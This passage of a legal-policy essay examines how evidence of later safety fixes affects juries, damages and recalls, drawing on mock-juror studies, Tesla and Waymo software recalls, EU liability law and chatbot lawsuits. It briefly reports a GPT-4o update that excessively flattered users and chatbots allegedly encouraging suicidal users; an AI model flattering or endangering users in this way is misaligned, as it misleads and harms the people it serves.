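The people in these experiments learned about a bad outcome, which jurors learn about in every trial regardless of the evidence rules. Eberwine argues that a later fix makes the bias worse because it also tells jurors what the defendant eventually decided was the right thing to do. Her main example is *Kenny v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1978), in which a man raped a woman on a poorly lit train platform and the authority installed a new fluorescent light four days later. The judge told the jurors not to treat the light as evidence of negligence, but Eberwine thinks the light probably influenced them anyway. Her argument is plausible, but testing it requires comparing jurors who hear about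 a fix with jurors who hear the same evidence without it.

### The staircase and the snowboard

Bernard Chao, a law professor at the University of Denver, and Kylie Santos, one of Chao's students, made that comparison. *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao and Santos, 2019) describes two experiments that together involved more than 1,700 mock jurors. Chao and Santos found only one older study specifically on Rule 407, and none that covered damages.

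In one case, a tenant fell down a steep staircase and sued the landlord for negligence. In the other, an injured snowboarder sued the manufacturer for a defective design. Chao reports in *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* that each juror watched one narrated slideshow of about 15 to 17 minutes, in which lawyers for both sides argued and a judge explained the law. The jurors then decided whether the defendant was liable and, if so, the amount of damages and the plaintiff's share of the fault.

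Each version of a case kept what the previous one contained and added something.

| Added element | Staircase | Snowboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | The basic case | The maker argues that the board was as safe as it could be while letting customers choose their bindings |
| Dispute over feasibility | The landlord argues that safer stairs were not feasible | No separate version |
| Later fix | The landlord later added a landing | The maker later produced a safer design |
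| Simple instruction | The judge says that jurors may use the fix for one purpose but not another | The same |
| Explained instruction | The judge adds that the rule encourages people to fix problems | The same |

In both cases, jurors who heard about the fix were more likely to find the defendant liable. The effect was smaller for the snowboard but still sizable and statistically significant. All the jurors knew about the injury, so hindsight about the accident can't explain the difference.

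The two cases differed in almost everything, including the legal claim, so it is hard to tell why the staircase produced the larger effect. The wording of the claim may matter by itself. Cupp and Polage gave mock jurors the same legal standard in the language of either negligence or strict liability. They found some support for the idea that negligence language helps plaintiffs, perhaps because it appeals to feelings about fairness and fault.

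### Why a plaintiff can win more often and collect no more

In the snowboard case, evidence of the redesign lowered average damages from $310,000 to $259,000 and raised the plaintiff's share of the fault from 31% to 46%. Neither change was statistically significant by the usual standard, a p-value below .05. The p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the evidence had no effect, was .076 for damages and .11 for the share of fault. The plaintiff's net award, which is the damages reduced in proportion to the plaintiff's fault, did fall significantly, with a p-value of .04. That is still fairly weak evidence, because researchers who make several comparisons can easily get one result at .04 by luck.

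A plaintiff's expected recovery is the chance of winning multiplied by the net award. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of the net award in each version:

- Without the redesign: $310,000 × 0.69 = about $214,000
- With the redesign: $259,000 × 0.54 = about $140,000

The net award falls by about 35%, so the plaintiff's chance of winning has to rise by about half to break even. A plaintiff with a 40% chance without the evidence, a number chosen only for illustration, expects to recover about $86,000 and needs a 61% chance with the evidence to match it. A plaintiff who starts with a 70% chance expects about $150,000 and can't gain from the evidence, because even certain victory would bring only $140,000.

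Chao and Santos found no statistically significant difference in expected recovery between any of their versions. The two effects may have canceled out, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. Based on the same two effects, Chao advises lawyers that a plaintiff should want the evidence admitted when liability is in serious doubt but may want it excluded when the main dispute is about money, and that a defendant should want the opposite.

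Chao and Santos hypothesize that the redesign made the manufacturer look less blameworthy, and that jurors award less against a defendant they blame less. Another possibility is that the evidence changed which jurors set damages, since only those who found the manufacturer liable did so. The evidence presumably persuaded some jurors who would otherwise have sided with the manufacturer, and these doubtful jurors may have awarded less and blamed the snowboarder more. That would lower the average award even if the redesign improved nobody's opinion of the company, and it would also help explain why the snowboarder's share of the fault went up.

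The staircase experiment showed no significant effect on damages. Chao suggests that fixing stairs may not seem as admirable as redesigning a snowboard.

### Instructions to disregard the fix

When a judge admits evidence of a fix for a limited purpose, the usual remedy is an instruction to the jury. Under Massachusetts guidance, for example, if a party asks, the judge tells the jury that it can't treat the fix as an admission of negligence or fault.

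A simple instruction of this kind seemed to lower liability findings slightly in the staircase case, but the change was not significant, and it had no apparent effect in the snowboard case. An instruction that explained the reason for the rule significantly reduced liability findings in the staircase case, though it did not remove the whole effect of the fix. It also reduced them in the snowboard case, but not significantly. The explained instruction lowered liability findings more than the simple one in both cases, but that difference was also not significant.

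An explanation seems worth giving, since it takes a judge about a minute. But it may not be enough in *Raine*, where jurors might have to consider the parental alerts on some claims and ignore them on others. Jurors can more easily use a fix only as proof that a safer design was possible than hold it against the product but not the company.

### What carries over to a chatbot

The liability effect probably carries over to other cases, because it appeared in two quite different ones, but its size may differ. Chao and Santos paid jurors recruited online a few dollars, and the jurors gave their verdicts without deliberating. Deliberation might weaken the effect if one juror points out that the company couldn't have known. It might also strengthen the effect, since Eberwine reports that people in groups more often felt they had known something all along.

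Jurors may also see a fix to a guardrail differently from a fix to a staircase. They may take a quick fix as a sign that an earlier one would have been easy, and they may give the developer little credit for good citizenship if it acted only after a lawsuit. None of the versions in the table tested how quickly the defendant made the fix or whether a complaint came first.

A chatbot developer should rely least on the fall in net awards. More than half of that fall came from jurors putting more blame on the snowboarder. If the snowboarder's share of the fault had stayed at 31%, the net award would have fallen by about 16% instead of 35%. Jurors may be much less willing to blame a 16-year-old who died by suicide.

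Excluding evidence of a later AI guardrail may also accomplish less than excluding evidence of a later staircase repair. OpenAI has publicized its parental controls, so some jurors will already know about them.

### Whether excluding the evidence leads to repairs

Lawyers have argued for decades, with almost no data, about whether Rule 407 encourages repairs. In *Herndon v. Seven Bar Flying Service* (1983), a federal appeals court said there was no evidence that manufacturers knew about the rule or changed their behavior because of it. Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, a teaching note on evidence law, raises the same doubt about a hypothetical homeowner whose roof has dropped ice on a pedestrian. The homeowner has quite possibly never heard of the rule and will decide whether to put up a barrier for other reasons. The note adds that critics of the rule have no more data than its supporters.

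In *Subsequent Remedial Measures 2000 and Beyond*, Carver (2000) replies that frequently sued companies do know the rule. Carver, a lawyer who represents manufacturers, cites articles written for them, a 1987 guide that advised companies on wording recall notices with the rule in mind, and a 1989 report in which a lawyer for Piper Aircraft discussed the economic incentive to delay fixes. This is decent evidence that large manufacturers know the rule, but a company that objects to it may still make repairs.

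A company that knows the rule may have stronger reasons to make repairs anyway. The California Supreme Court mentioned bad publicity and further lawsuits in *Ault*, and the Harvard note adds that leaving a known danger in place could help later plaintiffs prove gross negligence and win punitive damages. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that product liability itself is often unwarranted where market forces and regulation are strong. If the threat of liability adds little to safety in those markets, an evidence rule presumably adds even less. The chatbot market may not be one of them yet, since a parent can't easily check how a chatbot will respond to a child in distress.

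Carver uses a simple cost model to answer *Ault*. A manufacturer has sold one product and will build another. Each has a 10% chance of causing an accident with a loss of 1,000, and the manufacturer has a 50% chance of losing in court if an accident happens, so the expected liability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 per product. A fix to the new product costs 10 and cuts the chance of an accident to 7% and the chance of losing in court to 40%. This lowers the new product's expected liability to 28, or 38 including the fix. Carver assumes that if courts admit evidence of the fix, the manufacturer's chance of losing a case about the old product rises to 75%.

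| Choice | Old product | New product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fix, all courts exclude the evidence | 50 | 38 | 88 |
| Fix, half of the cases are in courts that admit it | 62.5 | 38 | 100.5 |
| Fix, all courts admit it | 75 | 38 | 113 |

The manufacturer makes the fix only if all courts exclude the evidence, even though the fix would prevent accident losses greater than its cost. With these numbers, the fix saves 12 on each new product but adds 25 to the cost of each old one. If courts admit the evidence, a mass producer would therefore make the fix only if it expected to build more than twice as many products as it had already sold.

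Carver also models a recall, which is closer to a chatbot because the fix reaches products already in use. Evidence of the fix then matters only in cases about accidents that have already happened. In Carver's example, 400 of 5,000 products have been in accidents. Doing nothing costs 430,000 in total, while making the fix costs 374,800 if courts exclude the evidence and 474,800 if they admit it. Carver says the manufacturer would make the fix even if courts admit the evidence, as long as there have been 337 accidents or fewer. But that limit compares the cost of making the fix after 337 accidents with the cost of doing nothing after 400. If both costs are calculated for the same number of accidents, the limit is 229.

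Extending a software fix to one more user costs almost nothing, so whether the fix saves the developer money depends mostly on how many injuries it expects in the future compared with the past. On Carver's probabilities, evidence of the fix adds 250 to the expected cost of each past injury, and the fix saves 220 for each injury that would otherwise have followed. Even if every court admits the evidence, the developer gains from the fix when it would otherwise expect at least 1.14 future injuries for every past one. A chatbot that is gaining users quickly could easily meet that condition, but one that is losing users might not, and the rule is most likely to influence developers in that second position.

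Carver's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the evidence makes plaintiffs win more often without changing what they collect. If net awards also fell by 35%, as they did in the snowboard case, the expected liability for the old product in Carver's example would be about 49 instead of 75. The manufacturer would then make the fix even if all courts admitted the evidence. One experiment can't establish that awards fall this way in real trials.

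Carver acknowledges a "vacuum" of hard evidence, and Harvard's *The Aluminum Gear Box*, another teaching note, finds that neither side has data on whether the rule changes how mass producers behave. Comparing states wouldn't help much, because a carmaker sells the same car in Rhode Island, which admits evidence of later fixes, and in Massachusetts, which excludes it as proof of negligence. A chatbot developer likewise tends to run one service for the whole country. Landlords would be easier to study, because a researcher could compare how soon they repair a staircase after a fall on each side of the state border, though we might not learn much from this about a company with a large legal department.

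## Recalls, where fixing the product is a legal duty

American carmakers have much less choice about whether to repair a dangerous product than the debate over Rule 407 assumes. Once a carmaker decides that its cars have a safety defect, federal law requires it to tell the government and the owners and to fix the cars for free. This formal, supervised process is called a recall, and a software update can be enough to complete it. Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo have recalled automated driving systems this way, so their filings show how recalls work for software that changes all the time.

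### How a vehicle recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) supervises vehicle recalls. According to its *Recalls* page, the grounds for a recall are an unreasonable safety risk or a failure to meet minimum safety standards. The recalls discussed here all rest on the first ground. The table lists the main steps in a recall alongside the dates of Tesla's Autopilot recall, the one at issue in *Benavides*.

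| Step | What the law requires | Tesla's Autopilot recall |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The maker decides in good faith whether a safety defect exists | December 5, 2023 |
| Report | The maker reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days | December 12, 2023, the fifth working day |
| Notice | The maker writes to owners within 60 days of the report | Planned for February 10, 2024, the 60th day |
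| Remedy | The maker repairs or replaces the car, or refunds the price | Software update, starting about December 12, 2023 |
| Progress | The maker files quarterly completion figures | Eight reports, the last in January 2026 |
| Review | NHTSA may investigate whether the remedy is adequate | Opened April 25, 2024 |

The five days run from the maker's decision, which gives the maker some control over the timing. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, more than two years before Tesla decided to recall it. A maker can't put off the decision forever, because NHTSA can order a recall itself and can penalize a company that should have recognized the defect sooner. But NHTSA rarely issues an order, and most recalls are "voluntary", meaning only that the maker acted before the agency forced it to. Some investigations end without a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry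 into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The recall covered 2,031,220 cars built between October 2012 and December 2023. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla described the defect as a weakness in the controls on Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that helps to steer. The company wrote that in some circumstances those controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Drivers had relied on the system too much, and it had done too little to stop them. Because the defect was a weak safeguard rather than a broken part, this recall is a closer parallel to a chatbot case than a recall for bad brakes would be.

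NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five parts of the remedy:

- An option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this option on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.
- Stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic controls off the highway.
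- Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has repeatedly had to cut off.
- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two of the models.

Tesla sent the update over the air and reached most of the cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 1,821,966 cars remedied in the first report, about 90%, and 2,007,492 in the report of January 28, 2026, about 98.8%. That left 23,728. When a recall requires a trip to a garage, a quarter or more of the cars often go unrepaired. (The same table shows no cars at all as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of two million cars, some of them more than ten years old.)

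These figures count the cars that received the update but don't measure whether it made anyone safer. A car counts as remedied even if its owner has never turned on the one-pull option, which was off by default in cars already on the road.

NHTSA began to doubt the remedy within five months. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The agency had found 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of control on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental override of the steering. All three types had appeared in the original investigation, in which NHTSA had linked apparent misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

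Even a good remedy would leave some crashes, so twenty among two million cars don't show that this one failed. The agency needed to compare crashes with the distance driven on Autopilot, with and without the update, so it asked Tesla for weekly mileages. The agency's other evidence against the remedy was stronger. When testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. Drivers could switch the one-pull option off again, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring after releasing it. A software remedy can therefore weaken after the maker has reported it as installed, which rarely happens to a new brake part.

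NHTSA also asked about two updates Tesla had released outside the recall, one to reduce skidding on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Both addressed problems the agency had raised before the recall. If Tesla could call them ordinary improvements, it would not have to report a defect, notify owners or file completion figures for them. Any recall system for continually updated software needs a way to decide which updates count as recall fixes, and the company that writes the updates has an interest in keeping that number low.

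The query still appears to be open, more than two and a half years after it began.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns the robotaxis it operates and updates them all itself, much as a chatbot developer runs its own service. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. As the new software spread through the fleet, some cars that had stopped for a school bus started moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had wrongly determined that the cars were blocking the bus and should get out of its way. The feature that made cars yield to buses existed before the update but caused this behavior only afterward.

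Waymo first recorded one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus on September 22. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. Meanwhile, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children traveled to and from school. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to file one.

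Waymo had finished the repair by the time it filed, and it had no owners to notify because it owned every car. The filing still mattered because it put the company's account of the cause on the public record, along with 12 traffic citations and the date of each decision. It also gave the regulator a specific promise to check.

NHTSA is now checking Waymo's fix. On November 9, 2026, the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't order recalls, is separately examining incidents in Austin in January 2026. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête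 sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), though schools were closed for part of that time. NHTSA will have to determine whether the fix failed, or whether it corrected the fault Waymo described but the cars kept passing buses for some other reason.

Waymo's next recalls show a remedy made in stages. On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy until the company finishes a permanent one. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall dates Waymo's report to May 1, five working days after the company decided on the recall.

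In the same spring, several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving after incidents in Phoenix, and again in May after seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says all its driverless cars had new software by June 29. But on November 30 the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The June update may not have covered some kinds of closure.

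A chatbot developer could copy the interim remedy. If it found that its model was handling long conversations about self-harm badly, it could end such conversations or route them to a safer model within hours, and spend weeks retraining the original model. The restriction would make the chatbot less useful in the meantime, as the freeway ban did with Waymo's service, so the developer would have a reason to finish the permanent fix.

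### The fast track for consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers goods such as toys and appliances, rewards companies that act quickly to recall a product. A company must report within 24 hours of learning facts that reasonably suggest a potentially serious defect, though it may first take about ten working days to investigate. The agency's staff then normally make a preliminary determination of whether the product presents a substantial hazard. Under the Fast Track program, which began in 1995, the staff skip that step if the company is ready to begin a recall within 20 working days of its report. A company can report and still deny that the product is defective.

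Avoiding an official finding of hazard helps a company because anyone suing it could use such a finding. Tesla got no similar protection. After its recall, NHTSA published its conclusion that Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit what Autopilot let drivers do, and that this mismatch had left a "critical safety gap". Tesla had written in its recall filing that it did not concur with the agency's analysis.

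A similar program for AI would encourage developers to come forward. But 20 working days is a long time for a developer that can add a filter in an afternoon, so the reward would often go to companies that had already made the change. Skipping the finding can also make it harder to tell later whether the fix dealt with the danger, because no agency has worked out how the danger arises. In the Autopilot query, NHTSA could test the remedy against three types of crash because it had already sorted the crashes.

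### Recalls as evidence in court

In an American lawsuit, a plaintiff can use a recall from before the accident to show that the maker knew of the danger. Courts usually want separate proof that the plaintiff's own car had the defect, because a recall may cover thousands of cars when only a few are faulty. This is much easier to prove when the defect is in software. Tesla and Waymo, for example, have both recalled vehicles over software and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The plaintiff still has to prove that the defect caused the accident, and the maker may argue that a distracted driver caused it instead.

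Rule 407 or a state version of it may apply to a recall after the accident, though Carver observes that lawyers invoke the rule less often for recalls than for changes to a product line. In *Chase v. General Motors* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the rule did cover a later recall. A New York appeals court had taken a different view in *Barry v. Manglass* (1976), reasoning that federal law already makes carmakers send recall letters, so they need no encouragement from an evidence rule. Whether the evidence is allowed can also depend on the wording of a state's rule. According to Carver, in 2000 Hawaii expressly allowed later measures as proof of a dangerous defect in product cases, while Nebraska treated the sale of a defective product as culpable conduct and so excluded evidence of later measures.

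Courts that exclude only voluntary measures may find a recall hard to classify. Tesla called its recall voluntary, but the recall followed seven weeks of meetings in which NHTSA explained that it expected one. The difficulty with *Barry* is that the duty to recall begins when the company itself decides that a defect exists, and the company may take longer to decide if it expects a jury to hear about the decision.

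Defendants may sometimes want the recall in evidence, though Tesla presumably did not in *Benavides*. Custodio (2024), a lawyer for injured people who is scathing about the company in *Tesla recalls*, concedes that jurors might see the Autopilot recall as the act of a responsible carmaker. Custodio also suggests that Tesla's record of recalls and its public disagreement with NHTSA could undermine that impression.

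### Duties to warn or recall after a sale

Chatbots have no agency like NHTSA in the United States, so an injured person would have to rely on the general law of negligence, which imposes only limited duties after a sale. Many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law on injuries. Its section 10 would have a seller warn past buyers if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

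1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it.
3. The seller can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The second and third conditions often protect a company that sold a machine through dealers 20 years ago and doesn't know who owns it now. They would rarely protect a chatbot developer, which can show every user a message at their next login. The dispute would mostly be about the first condition, which concerns when the developer knew or should have known.

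Section 11 protects sellers far more. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has required a recall, or if the seller has begun one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The Michigan Supreme Court likewise refused to create a general duty to recall or retrofit in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995). Courts have worried about the expense of finding and rebuilding old products, and have thought legislatures and agencies could weigh it better. Expense is a weak reason when a company can change its product for every user from its own servers. The exception for voluntary recalls is also awkward, because a developer that starts to fix a danger may take on a duty it would have avoided by doing nothing.

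California is less reluctant, and its standard jury instructions allow a negligence claim against a manufacturer that failed to recall or retrofit a product when a reasonable manufacturer would have done so. In a case like *Raine*, such a claim would shift attention from how OpenAI designed GPT-4o to what it did in the months between the release and the death. Since section 1151 would bar the family from using a fix made after the death to prove negligence, they would need earlier internal messages showing what the company knew and which fixes it had discussed.

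### The European Union's approach

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with later fixes more openly than American law does. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, which American courts still dispute, and covers medically recognized harm to mental health as well as physical injury. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

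Article 7 governs the first of these. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including any recall of the product or other relevant safety intervention by an authority or by a company responsible for the product. A recall counts toward a finding of defect but does not settle it, and the directive's preamble says that such interventions do not in themselves create a presumption of defect.

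The same article also protects companies that improve their products. A court may not find a product defective just because a better one, including an update or upgrade, is or later becomes available. Suppose a developer adds a filter to its chatbot a month after a user is hurt. The user can present the filter as a safety intervention, but needs other evidence to win. Rule 407 controls whether an American jury learns of the fix, whereas Article 7 lets a European judge hear about it but limits how much it can count. The European approach seems better for judges, who have to give reasons and can be corrected on appeal. It might work badly with jurors, given how strongly a later fix affected liability in Chao and Santos's experiments.

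Under Article 11, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defense if the defect was within its control and came from software, from an update, or from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". Being able to supply updates counts as control. Waymo's August 2025 release is an example of an update creating a defect. If a similar update in Europe had injured someone under the new law, the maker could not have defended itself by showing that its cars were safe when they first went into service.

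A later update can't prove a defect by itself, but a missing update can make the maker liable. These rules are compatible because the two articles apply at different stages. The claimant first has to show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and Article 7 lets the court look beyond the launch date if the maker still controls the product. Only after the claimant has shown this does Article 11 stop the maker from arguing that the a missing update doesn't matter because the product wasn't defective at launch. The hard cases will be about which updates are "necessary" to maintain safety. An update probably qualifies if it closes a known route to serious harm, but probably not if it only makes a fairly safe chatbot somewhat safer.

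The EU's Court of Justice considered a recall of possibly faulty products in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had found that a part in some pacemakers could decay and drain the battery, and had advised doctors to consider replacing them. The court held that every pacemaker in the affected group could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device had the fault, because patients are entitled to expect a very high level of safety from such a device. The reasoning may carry over to software, where every copy of a version has the same flaw, but the court relied heavily on the patients' vulnerability, so it might fit a chatbot for teenagers better than a tool for accountants.

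According to the new law's preamble, a product counts as newly available from the moment an update substantially modifies it. A chatbot launched in 2024 could therefore come under the new law after a substantial update in 2027, while a minor update would leave it under the old law. Courts will have to decide which updates are substantial.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states were supposed to have ready by December 9, 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The judge has to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, but that may not help if the law doesn't cover software. States have little freedom to change the main rules, though they may depart from the defense for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

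### What it would mean to recall an AI model

Companies have withdrawn AI models without a recall law requiring it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and began restoring the earlier version three days later. No law required OpenAI to report a defect, tell each user what had gone wrong, or file evidence that the older version was safer. OpenAI published an account of the episode but chose what to include.

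A recall would have to specify what the company is withdrawing. With a car, it is usually a part or a version of the software. With a chatbot, it could be the whole model, though changing the instructions or filters might be enough. Withdrawing the whole model can upset people who depend on it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A regulator might reasonably accept an interim restriction instead, as NHTSA did for floods.

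A recall duty for AI would also have to specify who gets the notice. For ChatGPT, that would obviously include its users, and perhaps the parents of young users. But many people use a model through another company's app without knowing which model it is. The developer would have to notify the app's maker, which would then have to notify its users, much as a carmaker's supplier depends on the carmaker to reach drivers. A notice would be useful even after the developer has fixed everything from its own servers, because someone may have followed dangerous medical advice before the fix.

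The EU's AI Act contains the clearest existing powers to recall AI systems. It defines a recall as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, and a withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also ask for safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a "systemic risk", roughly a danger on the scale of the whole EU. A provider that refuses risks a fine. If a provider of one of the most capable models offers its own safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This resembles the American fast track, with the advantage that the company can't quietly drop the safeguards afterwards. Once the relevant part of the Act applies, providers of high-risk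 systems, such as some used in hiring, will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that break the rules.

American powers are narrower. NHTSA covers only vehicles and their equipment, and it is doubtful that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could treat a chatbot as a consumer product. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models as part of settlements, beginning with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but that case concerned deceiving users about their photos and data, not a dangerous model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. This resembles the first step of a recall, but the law has no recall procedure. It also defines these incidents so narrowly that the suicide of one chatbot user would ordinarily not count.

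AI models are hardest to recall when people can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer can delete the files from its own page and ask hosting companies to do the same, but other people keep their copies and any modified versions. In 2024 Runway removed its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users kept a mirror of it there. Nobody could calculate a recall completion rate like Tesla's 98.8% for such a model, because nobody knows how many copies exist.

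California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, reflected this limit. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down the copies they controlled, but not other copies. The EU's liability directive also allows for this limit. A maker isn't liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that publishes weights as part of its business could still be liable for a flaw that was there from the start.

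A developer can make a later recall easier before it releases a model. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed that developers of the most advanced models keep control over access to them, prepare to restrict or shut them down, and agree with business customers beforehand that they may do so. Keeping control over access would disadvantage researchers and small companies that rely on downloadable models, which they can study and adapt without the developer's permission. The developer would also be the one to decide whether to withdraw a model, unless a court or regulator could order it to.

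## Later fixes, damages and court orders

No American agency can recall a chatbot the way NHTSA can recall a car, so courts hold most of the power to make a developer pay or change its product.

### Compensation

Compensatory damages are meant to put the injured person, as far as money can, where they would have been without the injury. A later fix doesn't change that purpose. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, including one over the suicide of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT for about three months. Even a perfect safeguard released the day after his death would not have reduced his family's loss.

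The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that several months of conversations with ChatGPT brought on psychosis, and they are now recovering. This kind of harm builds up over time, so a guardrail added partway through might have cut it short. The damages would then be lower, but only because the harm was smaller, and the developer would get no further reduction for its effort.

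Suppose a chatbot keeps telling people that a certain plumber is a convicted thief, and the plumber loses $5,000 a month in work as a result. If the developer blocks the false statement after four months, the loss is about $20,000, compared with $60,000 if it waits a year. Some customers may never come back even after the fix, and the plumber can claim for that lost work too.

A fix can also shift some of the loss onto the injured person, who can't recover damages for harm they could reasonably have avoided. If the developer sends the plumber a working form for removing false statements and the plumber ignores it for six months, a court may refuse to award most of the losses from those months. This argument would be much weaker against someone in psychosis, who can hardly be blamed for not turning on a safety setting.

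### Punitive damages

Punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, which gives its later conduct more weight. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *549.20 Punitive Damages*, a plaintiff must first prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant deliberately disregarded other people's rights or safety. A later fix can't undo that disregard, but it can affect the amount awarded. The factors include the seriousness of the danger, how profitable the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether anyone concealed it, and "the attitude and conduct of the defendant upon discovery of the misconduct". Kansas has a similar list, and so does Oregon for product cases.

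The speed of a fix can count for or against a developer, depending on the date from which it is measured. Suppose engineers find in January that their chatbot encourages suicidal users, a family sues in August, and the company adds a filter within a week. The response took a week if measured from the lawsuit, but seven months if measured from January. January seems the better starting point, since the company already knew about the problem. Concealment is a separate factor, so a developer that patched the flaw in February but told nobody might be credited for speed and faulted for concealment.

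Minnesota also lets either side ask for a trial in two stages. The jury decides on compensation first, without hearing evidence that matters only to punishment. If a fix matters only as a sign of the company's attitude, the jury won't hear about it until the second stage. This would stop the fix from lowering compensation by making the company look conscientious, as a fix may have done in the snowboard experiment.

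The argument for giving credit is partly about deterrence, because a company that has already repaired the danger needs less pressure to do so. It is also about blame, because most people judge a wrongdoer less harshly for putting things right without being forced to. The concern behind Rule 407 applies too, since a developer that expects no credit for a fix may delay it.

The reply is that a fix made only after a lawsuit shows what the lawsuit achieved, but reveals little about whether the company would act without one next time. Rival developers will also notice if fixing a danger late costs hardly more than fixing it early. Suppose a guardrail costs $2.4 million whenever the developer adds it. Without it, there is a 25% chance of a lawsuit that ends in $12 million of punitive damages and forces the developer to add the guardrail anyway. Leaving compensation aside, waiting costs 0.25 ×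 $14.4 million = $3.6 million on average, so adding the guardrail now is cheaper. If juries halve the award for companies that have made a fix by trial, waiting costs an average of 0.25 × $8.4 million = $2.1 million, which is less than the cost of adding the guardrail now.

The US Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in *BMW v. Gore* (1996). BMW had been selling repainted cars as new. After an Alabama jury awarded one buyer $4 million in punitive damages, the company changed its policy, and the buyer could point to the change as proof that a large award had been necessary. The Court said the change did not show whether a smaller award would have worked as well, and it struck down the award, which the state's highest court had already cut to $2 million. A fix made under pressure is therefore poor evidence that a company feels remorse or that so much pressure was needed.

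Credit for a fix should therefore depend mostly on how soon the company made it after learning of the danger. Parental alerts announced after the lawsuit would look very late if the jury in *Raine* believed the parents' allegation that OpenAI's executives knew of the danger before they launched GPT-4o, but prompt if it decided that OpenAI learned of the danger from the lawsuit. OpenAI says its improvements don't depend on litigation, which complicates any plea for credit. That position implies that the company was diligent all along, so the jury will want to know why the fix didn't come sooner.

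### Voluntary cessation

A court order governs future conduct, so a fix can remove the reason for it. Federal courts may decide only live disputes, and they must dismiss a case that has become "moot", meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything. A company could exploit this by stopping the disputed conduct after someone sues, getting the case dismissed, and starting again. The voluntary cessation rule exists to prevent this.

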